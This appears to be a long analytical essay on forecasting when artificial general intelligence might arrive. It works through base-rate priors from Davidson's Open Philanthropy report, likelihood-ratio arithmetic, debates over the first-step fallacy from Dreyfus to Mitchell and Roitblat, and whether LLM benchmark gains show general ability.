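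A sceptic could answer that someone in 1900 could have drawn up a similar list, with railways, electricity and record economic growth on it. A more basic problem with using this argument against near AGI is that its tiny probabilities apply to a century's rank in history, and they are of very little use in judging whether engineers will build a particular machine. AGI could arrive in 2032 without making this the most important century, because something bigger might happen later or because AGI might matter less than Karnofsky expects. Historians can likewise accept that the Industrial Revolution happened, and that it changed life almost everywhere, without showing that it fell in the most important century.

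### Seventy years without AGI

A more useful starting point is the record of attempts to build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) estimates how likely AGI should seem to someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Every year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His estimate ignores what LLMs can do, so a forecaster can start from it and then add the evidence from LLMs without counting that evidence twice.

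Davidson begins with a rule that Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2), as if there had already been one success and one failure before the trials began. This is far too optimistic about the early years, since it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the people at Dartmouth would have used this rule to put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. That figure also depends on the length of a trial, and becomes 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones.

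Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, f. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then:

1/(n + 1/f)

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. If f is 1/300, the yearly chance starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/370 after 70 failures. To find the chance of success within the next k years, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each year and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

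k ÷ (n + k + 1/f − 1)

As of 2026, about 70 years have passed without AGI, so n = 70. The probability of AGI in the next ten years is then 10 ÷ 379, or about 2.6%, if f = 1/300, and 10 ÷ 179, or about 5.6%, if f = 1/100.

The formula assumes some number of imaginary successes, which determines how quickly to learn from failure. Davidson mostly uses one, as Laplace did. Using a half would make every failed year count double. He thinks values between a half and one give sensible results, and that the choice makes little difference when f is small.

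#### Choosing the first-year chance

Nearly everything depends on f, which Davidson sets by comparing AGI with four groups of cases, known as reference classes. The group he considers most informative is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and derives a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Developments that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, provide the best data but resemble AGI the least. The last group is technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If f were much above 1/100 for all of them, we should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade.

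Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, but describes all four arguments as fairly weak. The strongest reason for doubt is selection bias, since a list of scientific successes leaves out projects like alchemy, which people pursued for centuries without turning lead into gold. He tries to correct for this in his cautious estimate, but nobody has a complete list of failures to check it against.

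A commenter on Epoch AI's guide *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the more sweeping objection that the whole method is "useless" because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. This goes too far, because f also has a meaning that doesn't depend on what happened in 1956. With one imaginary success, a value of 1/300 means a 25% chance of AGI within a century of serious effort and an even chance within 299 years. People can understand those numbers and give reasons for higher or lower ones.

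#### What the failures show

The formula implies that decades of failed attempts to build AGI do little on their own to show that it is unlikely to come soon, though sceptics sometimes argue this. If f is 1/300, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance by less than a fifth. If f is 1/1000, they barely change it. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, makes little difference too. Technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that Davidson counts all the years before 1956 as only about 140 to 220 modern ones. For f = 1/300, this reduces his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2021, from about 4% to about 3%.

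A very low forecast therefore requires either a very low f or evidence about AI itself. For the formula alone to give Bouchard's 0.1% for the seven years to 2032, f would have to be about 1/7,000. That means someone in 1956 would have had to think it would take roughly 7,000 years of research to reach an even chance of AGI. Davidson thinks any f below 1/3,000 is difficult to justify.

#### Counting researchers and computing power

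Years are a crude measure of effort, because a year in which the field doubles in size should count for more than one with no growth. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He sets the chance per trial so that the calculation gives the same answer as before for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. But he estimates that AI research has been growing at about 11% a year, which gives it about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field.

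This adds to both past failures and future chances, but the added chances have a larger effect. In 2021, the 64 failed years counted as about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (159 + 40 + 299), or about 8%, compared with 4% using calendar years. The same calculation for the ten years from 2026 gives about 5%, if growth has continued at the same rate.

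Counting computing power raises the figure further, to Davidson's central estimate of 15% by 2036. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion. Davidson expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036, while spending on the largest training run rose from under $5 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Much of all the growth in computing power for AI would then happen in a short period. He also gives half the weight to the view that earlier failures hardly count, because computers as powerful as a brain became affordable only around 2000.

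Anyone who starts from 15% has already accepted part of the case for LLMs, since the calculation assumes that more computing power brings AGI closer. They can't then count the growth in computing power as further evidence.

In 2021, Davidson combined the three measures, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His estimate falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, mainly because fewer years are left. The lower figure is the better starting point for a forecaster in 2026, although it still relies on his 2021 projections of research and computing power.

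Assuming that AGI requires several separate breakthroughs raises, rather than lowers, Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036. When he treats AGI as two independent achievements and keeps a 25% chance of success in the first century, the estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. With a hundred achievements, it rises to 6.9%. Needing more achievements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the fixed 25% falls in later ones. This result depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Someone with good reason to think that several are missing, as Bach and LeCun believe, should go below Davidson's estimate.

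The method's main limitation is that it ignores how advanced AI already is. It would give the same answer whether the best AI in the world was a chess program or a system one step short of AGI. Davidson acknowledges that this made his figures for the first few years too high in 2021, when AI systems were obviously far from AGI. The method also responds poorly to changes in the definition of AGI, because a slightly easier or harder version would bring to mind the same past cases. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco combined Davidson's forecast with a survey of AI researchers and a model based on the computing power of brains. They gave more weight to forecasts with narrower date ranges, and Davidson's received only 5%. It is reasonable to give such a vague forecast less weight than more specific evidence, provided that the specific evidence is good.

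Karnofsky concludes from the report that forecasts like his do not face an enormous burden of proof. For 2036 this is clearly right, since going from 8% to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. His forecasts for later years need stronger evidence. Moving from Davidson's 13% for 2060 to 50% requires a ratio of about 6.7, and moving from 20% for 2100 to two thirds requires a ratio of 8.

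### Economic growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for more than 200 years. Karnofsky thinks growth could reach 100% a year or more if AI could automate research. A sceptic can object that the world doesn't change that fast, and that if AI were about to transform the economy, growth would already be speeding up.

Karnofsky gives no starting probability for this objection, but Laplace's rule can provide a rough one. If "explosive growth" means more than 30% a year, and each of the last 200 years counts as a failure to achieve it, the rule gives a chance of just under 5% that it will happen within the next ten years. Davidson's version, with f = 1/300, gives about 2%.

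Karnofsky finds the objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He replies that two centuries are a small part of economic history. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, another report for his foundation, finds that extending this pattern leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson, in a separate report on the same question, concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

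The recent record fits this reply badly. World output has doubled about three times since 1965, but annual growth has fallen from around 6% to around 3%, whereas earlier in history growth usually sped up over three doublings. One likely reason is that richer societies now have fewer children, so more wealth no longer produces more people with more ideas. The model behind the 2043–2065 projection also doesn't easily account for a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution, and its author recommends reading the projection loosely. If AI workers took the place of the missing people, growth could accelerate again after AGI, but that gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

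Even so, the growth record limits the probability of AGI only to the extent that AGI would cause explosive growth:

P(AGI) ≤ P(explosive growth) ÷ P(explosive growth | AGI)

If the chance of explosive growth within ten years is 2%, and AGI arriving in that time would have an 80% chance of causing it before the decade ends, then AGI can be at most 2.5% likely. If AGI would have only a 10% chance of causing it, AGI could be up to 20% likely. Even a system that matched people at every task done on a computer might not cause explosive growth for years, because it would need factories, permits and customers. So the growth record, though good evidence against a rapid economic transformation, is much weaker evidence against AGI.

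### Failed predictions of AGI

People have predicted AGI before and been wrong, so a sceptic may say that today's predictions are probably wrong too. This argument treats past AI forecasts as a reference class with a success rate of zero so far.

Karnofsky doubts that the history of AI forecasting is as bad as people think. He relies on a review by his foundation, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, which finds that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers often exaggerate even the enthusiasm of that period. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow programs for commercial use. On this account, there was one period of excessive optimism about AGI rather than a long series. The review's author thinks he would probably have found Hubert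 Dreyfus's criticism of early AI persuasive at the time, but can't be sure.

This history calls for some caution because, as Karnofsky notes in *AI Timelines*, nobody outside the foundation had formally reviewed it, whereas academics had reviewed Davidson's report. The choice of which predictions to include in the class also matters. A sceptic could fairly include Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists, even though it was not about AGI, because it is a case of an expert expecting too much from recent progress.

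The list of failed predictions, however long, is weaker evidence about the date of AGI than it seems. Everyone who predicted in the 1960s that AGI would come within 20 years was wrong, whether it arrives in 2032 or 2132. The failures are about equally probable either way, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. They are also largely the same failures that Davidson's method already counts, since a prediction of AGI by 1985 failed simply because there was no AGI in any year up to 1985.

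Past predictions are more useful for deciding how far to trust new ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that leading researchers would announce that AGI is near if it were, and a 60% chance that they would do so if it weren't. Their announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a starting probability of 4.6% to about 7%. If the chance of a false announcement is only 20%, the ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to about 18%. If experts did stay quiet about AGI for decades after 1973, as Karnofsky believes, their present excitement is stronger evidence than it would be if they had been excited all along.

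Karnofsky also objects more generally to arguments of this type. Some people, at some time, will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. In *AI Timelines* he applies this to sceptics who want to wait until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus. He asks how a true idea could ever gain acceptance if everyone ignored every idea without a consensus behind it. This is a good objection to refusing to look at the evidence, but not to starting from a low probability, because strong enough evidence can overcome any starting probability above zero.

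### The size of the burden

The table shows the likelihood ratio that the total evidence about AI would need in order to raise several starting probabilities to 10%, 50% or 90%.

| Starting probability | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Davidson, by 2036, as seen from 2021) | 1.3 | 11.5 | 104 |
| 4.6% (Davidson, by 2036, if no AGI by the end of 2025) | 2.3 | 21 | 187 |
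| 2.6% (ten years from 2026, f = 1/300) | 4.1 | 37 | 332 |
| 0.1% (Bouchard's upper limit, by 2032) | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |

The burden of proof depends heavily on the probability claimed. Someone who says there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 needs only modest evidence, unless the starting probability is as low as 0.1%. Someone who says the chance is 90% needs evidence around 80 times as strong, given the same starting probability. An earlier date also raises the burden. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the four years to 2030 starts at about 1.1%, and reaching 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 92.

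The table uses 0.1% just as an example of a very low starting point. Bouchard reached that figure only after considering the evidence about LLMs. With f = 1/300, the probability of AGI in the seven years to 2032 starts at about 1.9%. Lowering this to 0.1% would take evidence that is about 19 times more probable if AGI isn't coming by 2032 than if it is.

None of these starting points makes near AGI as improbable as a miracle. A likelihood ratio of 21 is the sort of support a good medical test gives to a diagnosis. It is harder to judge whether the evidence from LLMs is that strong. Impressive test results are more probable if AGI is near, but they may also be quite probable if it isn't, because developers could make models much better at tests without getting close to AGI.

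### Ten gains with one cause

A proponent might try to reach a high likelihood ratio by combining many results. Suppose LLMs make large gains on ten benchmarks, and each gain is twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is not. If the ten results were independent, one could multiply their likelihood ratios to get 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That would raise a starting probability of 4.6% to 98%, and even one of 0.1% to just over 50%.

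But the results are unlikely to be independent, since the same model often produces all of them. Suppose that one improvement in training, such as a better way to practise on tasks that a program can score, raises performance on all ten benchmarks, and that no score would rise without it. Suppose also that developers would find this improvement with 80% probability if AGI were near and 40% if it weren't. The first gain shows that they have found it, and has a likelihood ratio of 2. The other nine gains are then certain whether or not AGI is near, so each has a ratio of 1. Together, the ten gains raise the probability that AGI is near from 4.6% to about 9%, the same increase as from the first gain alone.

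Real benchmarks are noisier than this. A better-trained model may still fail to improve on a few tests, so a second or third result helps to confirm that the improvement is real. But if the scores are related to the arrival of AGI only through that improvement, no number of benchmarks can push the likelihood ratio above 2. They can make it certain that training has improved, but they don't show how strong that improvement is as evidence about AGI.

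The same caution applies to evidence against near AGI. If a model fails ten tests because it can't retain what it learns, a sceptic has found one weakness, not ten. The number of separate causes matters more than the number of scores. For example, a model that began to learn lasting skills on the job could strengthen the case for near AGI more than another ten gains on tests that a program can grade, because better training on such tests would not be enough to explain the new ability.

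## Whether success on narrow tasks is a step towards general intelligence

The argument's second premise is that LLMs are gaining general capability, not just the skills that the tests sample. Critics answer that this commits the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a path to the final goal. They are right that early success doesn't guarantee reaching the goal, but it can still be evidence for the premise. That evidence is weaker the more easily a system without general ability could have had the same success.

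### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it against AI research for decades. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

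A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered about one thirteen-millionth of the distance to the moon. Each branch brings it a little closer, and a chart of its height would show steady progress until it reached the top, but it can't get to the moon by climbing. Dreyfus also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who took their real successes with other substances as a sign that they would eventually make gold. He pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and learned to work on the nucleus of the atom.

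Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people committed the fallacy when they described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, as steps towards something much bigger. She thinks common sense keeps turning out to be the obstacle. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules supplied by human specialists, often failed in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out everyday knowledge that the specialists used without realising it. Ordinary language makes the fallacy easier to commit. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, Mitchell warned that people who describe a program as "reading" a text may assume that it does what a human reader does.

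The fallacy shows that an approach can succeed early and never reach its goal, but early success can still be evidence that an approach will work. Dreyfus came close to denying this in his later work, where he argued that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. Imagine a hundred approaches to AGI, five of which will eventually work. All five have early successes, and so do 38 of the 95 that will fail. An approach picked at random has a 5% chance of working, but one with early successes has a 5 in 43 chance, or about 12%. If instead 90 of the 95 failures start well, the chance is 5 in 95, barely above 5%.

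Promising starts in AI have often led to disappointment. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to grow into a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. The perceptron is an ancestor of today's neural networks, so it may have been a first step towards general intelligence, but the Navy underestimated how many more steps would be needed.

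Comparing LLMs to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is not much help in judging them. The comparison is convincing because everyone knows roughly how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. Nobody knows where the methods behind LLMs will stop working, so a critic who makes the comparison needs separate evidence of a limit.

### Papert's answer to Dreyfus

Dreyfus thought he had such evidence in the 1960s. He argued that intelligent activity falls into separate areas, that digital computers could handle only some of them, and that the difficulties researchers had run into suggested they were near the boundary. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an angry draft memo from MIT, Papert (1968) accused him of deciding that a problem is unsolvable whenever one particular algorithm fails to solve it.

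Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged for him to play a new one by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus also emphasized that a robot took minutes to pick up a block. According to Papert, the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow camera because it made the programs easier to change, and they cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's paper was in press. Dreyfus also never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

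Papert thought researchers could reasonably use limited successes to guide their next steps, and he compared AI with aviation. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk lasted twelve seconds, but its length was a poor measure of their progress. He thought the important advance was that they had stopped trying to build an aeroplane that was stable by itself and had built one that a pilot could control.

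Papert's comparison with the Wrights is as one-sided as the comparison with the monkey, since he chose a first step that everyone knows led to later progress. But it suggests that a narrow success is a better candidate for a first step if it solves part of a problem that any general system would also have to solve. The Wrights had made progress on control, which later aeroplanes also needed, whereas a monkey that climbs a tree has solved no part of the problem of building a rocket.

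Chess computers later beat the world champion, which is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's claim that AI was close to its limits. But Herbert Simon, whom Papert defends at length, was wrong when he predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Papert showed that AI's early failures were weak evidence about its limits, but he did not show that its early successes predicted how far it would get.

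### Learning from a few examples

GPT-3 more plausibly solved part of the general problem than Deep Blue did. In an online discussion of Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Richard Ngo (2021) agrees with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thinks it is misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, since it could pick up a task from a few examples (few-shot learning).

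GPT-3 could translate an English word into French after a user typed three example translations. Given examples of other tasks, the same model could also correct grammar or sort film reviews, without any change to its parameters. The chess computer Deep Blue could not have started playing draughts after seeing three games of it. An AGI would have to pick up new tasks, so a model that can do this even a little is a first step towards one.

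It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples. Its training text was full of English and French, so the examples may only have shown it which familiar task to perform. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who argue that LLMs follow instructions and have no potential to master new skills on their own. A task invented after training would be a better test than translation, because the model would have to rely more on the examples.

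Still, GPT-3 did lead to a machine that could carry on a conversation, which Mitchell had listed in 2021 among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on a successor to GPT-3, was doing it fluently. Ngo also suggested that if chess and Go had turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another participant objected that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. So far Ngo's suggestion has held up well for mathematics, at least for problems whose answers a program can check, as Astra's FrontierMath score shows.

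*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but calls GPT-3 "kinda general". It guesses that a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%, and concludes that GPT-3 is closer in orders of magnitude to general intelligence than to the chess program. The arithmetic is right, since the first gap is a factor of a thousand and the second a factor of a hundred. On a linear scale, however, GPT-3 is about one percentage point from the chess program and 99 from general intelligence. The percentages are guesses, and nothing about GPT-3 determines which scale to use.

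### What a passed test shows

Roitblat argues that it is a logical error to infer general intelligence from success on a test. The inference goes like this:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. The system passed the test.
3. Therefore it has general intelligence.

Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something else may explain why the system passed. In Roitblat's example, the fact that cookies are missing from the jar doesn't show who took them.

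AI researchers have often found explanations other than general intelligence for a program's success on a task. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the most successful programs did it by searching through possible moves and countermoves. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns. In the sentence "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Roitblat points out that a model might get both right just because it associates fear more with councillors and advocacy more with demonstrators.

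A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows why the method matters. Someone cuts two opposite corners, both red, off a draughts board with 64 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62? A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. Another could use the fact that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Both programs give the answer "no", so the answer alone doesn't reveal the method. On a board with a million squares, the first program would never finish, while the second would have no trouble.

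Roitblat goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause of a correct answer. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also reasons from an effect to a cause. The diagnosis isn't a proof, but it can be a good inference to the best explanation if measles would make the rash likely, other illnesses would make it unlikely, and measles was not too improbable to begin with.

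When an AI system passes a test, the main alternative to general ability as an explanation is usually a method that works only on that test. Suppose a system with general ability has a 90% chance of passing. If the questions and answers have been on the web for years, a system without general ability might have an 80% chance, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If the questions are new and unlike anything in the training data, that system's chance might be 5%, and the ratio rises to 18. Testing the domino programs on a bigger board follows the same principle, because the narrow method is likely to fail there.

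A rival explanation also has to be reasonably probable, not just possible. Roitblat describes a way to beat the original ARC-AGI test, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A developer could generate all the grid patterns that fit the test's constraints and pay people to label the rules. The model would then only have to report the labellers' answers. Roitblat calls this plausible and concludes that success on the test is not definitive evidence of progress towards AGI, but evidence can be strong without being definitive. A full-size grid has 900 squares, each of which can be any of ten colours, so there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible grids. The constraints rule out nearly all of them, but the labellers might still have an enormous number to cover, and the harder that would be, the less the scenario weakens the evidence.

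A more serious rival explanation is that the system has broad but limited ability. Roitblat distinguishes between well-structured problems, which have a definite goal, a set of possible moves and a way to check the answer, and ill-structured ones, in which much of the work is deciding what the problem is. For example, anyone tackling the flooding of Venice must decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or concentrate on reducing carbon in the atmosphere. A model that passed a thousand well-structured tests in unrelated subjects would be unlikely to have a separate trick for each. General intelligence would explain its success, but so would a general skill at well-structured problems, and another thousand tests like these would not show which explanation is right.

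Roitblat also thinks that people do most of the intelligent work for these models by choosing the training data, the network design, the task and the prompt. He compares a model to a runner who drives almost the whole marathon course and walks the last few feet. The comparison is unfair when people do this work only once, before training, because humans don't design their own brains either. It is much fairer when someone has to put every new problem into a suitable form before the model can start. Roitblat adds that current models could not solve "insight" problems that nobody has solved before. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof would be a strong counterexample if it survives scrutiny, although it wouldn't show that the model can decide for itself which problems to work on.

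### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Even if a system has all the skills that the tests measure, it may be bad at acquiring new ones. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argued in 2019 that AI researchers often switch between two ideas of intelligence, one based on success at particular tasks and the other on adaptability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning. ARC Prize's definition of AGI adds that a system must acquire new skills as efficiently as humans do.

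Two systems could translate equally well between a thousand languages but differ in how much text they need to learn another. If only a short grammar book and a few hundred sentences exist for the new language, one system might learn it while the other fails because it needs a billion words. A test on the original thousand languages would not have revealed this difference.

Yarrow Bouchard's definition of AGI also requires efficient learning, so a system that needed far more data than a person to acquire each of its skills would not qualify, however many skills it had. A developer could keep adding skills this way without ever producing an efficient learner. A growing list of skills therefore does not prove progress towards AGI in Bouchard's sense. This argument is weaker against someone who defines AGI as a system that can do most people's work, because an employer may not care how much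 data the system needed to learn a skill.

The opposite view is that enough breadth amounts to general intelligence in practice. Papert, who held an early version of this view, contrasted a "faculty theory", in which intelligence comes from some special property of the brain, with an "epistemological theory", in which it emerges from knowledge and operations on that knowledge. On the epistemological theory, a program with a single skill is not intelligent, but a very large system with enough knowledge might be. Papert also complained that critics can always ask for more. If a chess program plays well, they say that it didn't learn to play, and if it did learn, they say that it didn't learn by talking to people in English. However, Chollet distinguished skill from efficient learning before GPT-3 existed, so critics didn't invent the demand for efficient learning to explain away the latest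 models.

Whether breadth can replace learning depends on how much new tasks resemble old ones. Suppose a system can do 99% of the tasks in a job but can't learn, and each month 2% of the tasks, chosen at random, give way to new ones. If c is the share of new tasks that the system can already do, the share of the job it can do after n months is:

c + (0.99 − c) × 0.98ⁿ

If c is 95%, the system can still do about 96% of the job after five years. If c is 50%, it can do only about 65%. The initial 99% matters less over time, and the share of the job the system can do approaches c. An LLM trained on much of what people have written probably has a high c in a field where new tasks recombine published knowledge. It would do worse in a job full of unwritten local customs.

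A proponent can add that LLMs do learn within a task. A model can read a manual for new software and then use the software, as long as it still has the manual or some notes. If the model can keep good enough notes, an employer may not care that the network itself hasn't changed. But some skills are hard to put into notes, like knowing when a regular customer is about to complain. Whether developers can soon build systems that retain what they learn is a separate question that is important for any forecast.

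### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject an assumption behind most of the arguments so far, that it makes sense to ask how far a system has progressed from narrow to general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments broadens. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them. One scoring system might rate a machine at 3.56, while another, about equally reasonable, would give it a very different number.

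They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and never resembling a human being overall at any stage. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems". On their view, a bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. Nor does an excellent score on an IQ test show that a machine has the other abilities that may go with a high score in humans. Researchers have to measure whether AI systems' scores on different tests rise and fall together.

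Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue persuasively that there is no single scale, but we can still talk meaningfully about progress. If a new system can do everything its predecessor could and some other things as well, it is more general no matter how we weight the tasks. We need weights to compare systems that can each do things the other can't, such as an LLM and a person, and to judge how much progress is left to make. The lack of a single scale is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that LLMs are close to general intelligence than for the claim that they are becoming more general.

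The warning against relying on a small range of tasks also needs a qualification, because one failure can be very informative if many other tasks depend on the missing ability. Confusing strawberries with poodles may not stop a model from doing excellent accounting, but a model that retains nothing overnight, and can't make up for it with notes, will struggle in any job that builds on the previous day's work.

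### A calculator, AlphaGo and a learned expert

A pocket calculator isn't generally intelligent under any of these positions, but the reasons differ. Roitblat observes that a calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of problems, so the number of problems solved can't be a measure of general intelligence. Anyone who thinks breadth is enough therefore has to count kinds of problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is one correct way to do this, but they accept that some machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A calculator is surely one of them. Under Chollet's distinction, a calculator isn't generally intelligent because it never acquires a new skill.

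A narrow success can contribute to AGI without being evidence that AGI will arrive soon. Calculators may have been a step towards AGI, since LLMs are neural networks and depend on machines that can do enormous amounts of multiplication and addition quickly. But pointing to a calculator in 1975 as evidence that AGI was near would have been a bad argument, because calculators would have been just as good if AGI had been centuries away.

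AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, could learn, but only to play Go. Many definitions of AGI don't require physical skills such as baking a croissant, but AlphaGo couldn't provide a recipe either. It took in a position on a Go board and produced a move, so it could neither take in the request nor write an answer, and more practice at Go would not have changed this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against blaming a machine for failing in an environment that doesn't suit it, such as a self-driving car entered in a chess tournament. This is a good reason not to call AlphaGo stupid, but its abilities were still limited to Go.

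The method behind AlphaGo was more general than the program. The review that called GPT-3 "kinda general" points out how quickly DeepMind went from AlphaGo to MuZero, a system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Success at Go was therefore good evidence that the method could learn other games with clear scores, but much weaker evidence that it could learn baking or any other work where success is hard to score. An LLM is broader than AlphaGo in that it can at least write a croissant recipe and suggest why a croissant came out flat, though it has never handled dough.

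The positions differ most on a system that is expert in every written subject but can't learn a new job. Chollet's distinction implies that it has many skills but lacks the ability that matters most. It is not AGI by Bouchard's definition. Someone who thinks breadth is enough might call it AGI if most jobs require little beyond written knowledge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably describe it as highly general in some ways and narrow in others, and see no need to decide whether it is AGI. Roitblat would want to know how it arrived at its answers, and whether it could work out for itself what a new job required.

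Suppose this system starts work at a small insurance company, where the staff follow unwritten rules about which long-standing customers get exceptions. A human recruit picks these up within a few months. The system knows all of insurance law, but each week it forgets the exceptions it saw the week before, so until this is fixed a person would have to learn the job and explain it to the system every week. If a page of notes is enough to fix this, the system needed only a modest addition to its existing expertise, and its success in written subjects was a large step towards a system that can do the job. If notes don't work, and lasting learning requires a different kind of system, the same exam results are little evidence of how close that system is.

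## What test results up to late 2026 show about generality

LLMs' scores on tests of very different subjects have risen together. In 2026 one model mastered a set of unfamiliar games, and another helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results are strong evidence that the gains extend well beyond questions the models have practised on, at least where a program can check the answer. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary paid work and open-ended research, which are harder to score and where the same models do less well.

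### What a benchmark measures

Researchers judge a test by its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school math word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It counts an answer as correct if the answer exactly matches the stored one. A high score shows that a model can answer these problems. To conclude that the model can reason mathematically, researchers would also need to know that the score predicts success on other mathematical tasks and doesn't mainly reflect something else, such as having seen the problems in training.

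In 2025 James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, argued that this kind of evidence is mostly missing for LLMs. He was responding to an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who claimed that within five years models would surpass the smartest human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain. According to Fodor, their only evidence for this was rising benchmark scores. Psychologists do extensive work to check whether an intelligence test predicts anything beyond itself. Fodor thought that researchers had done far less of this for LLM benchmarks, and that the work they had done often showed models overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the ability behind it. He cited a mathematics test too new to be in the training data, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored less than 5%.

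That example is now out of date, as Astra's results in mathematics show. But Fodor's main complaint is about whether tests have been validated, so it applies even when a model scores 98%.

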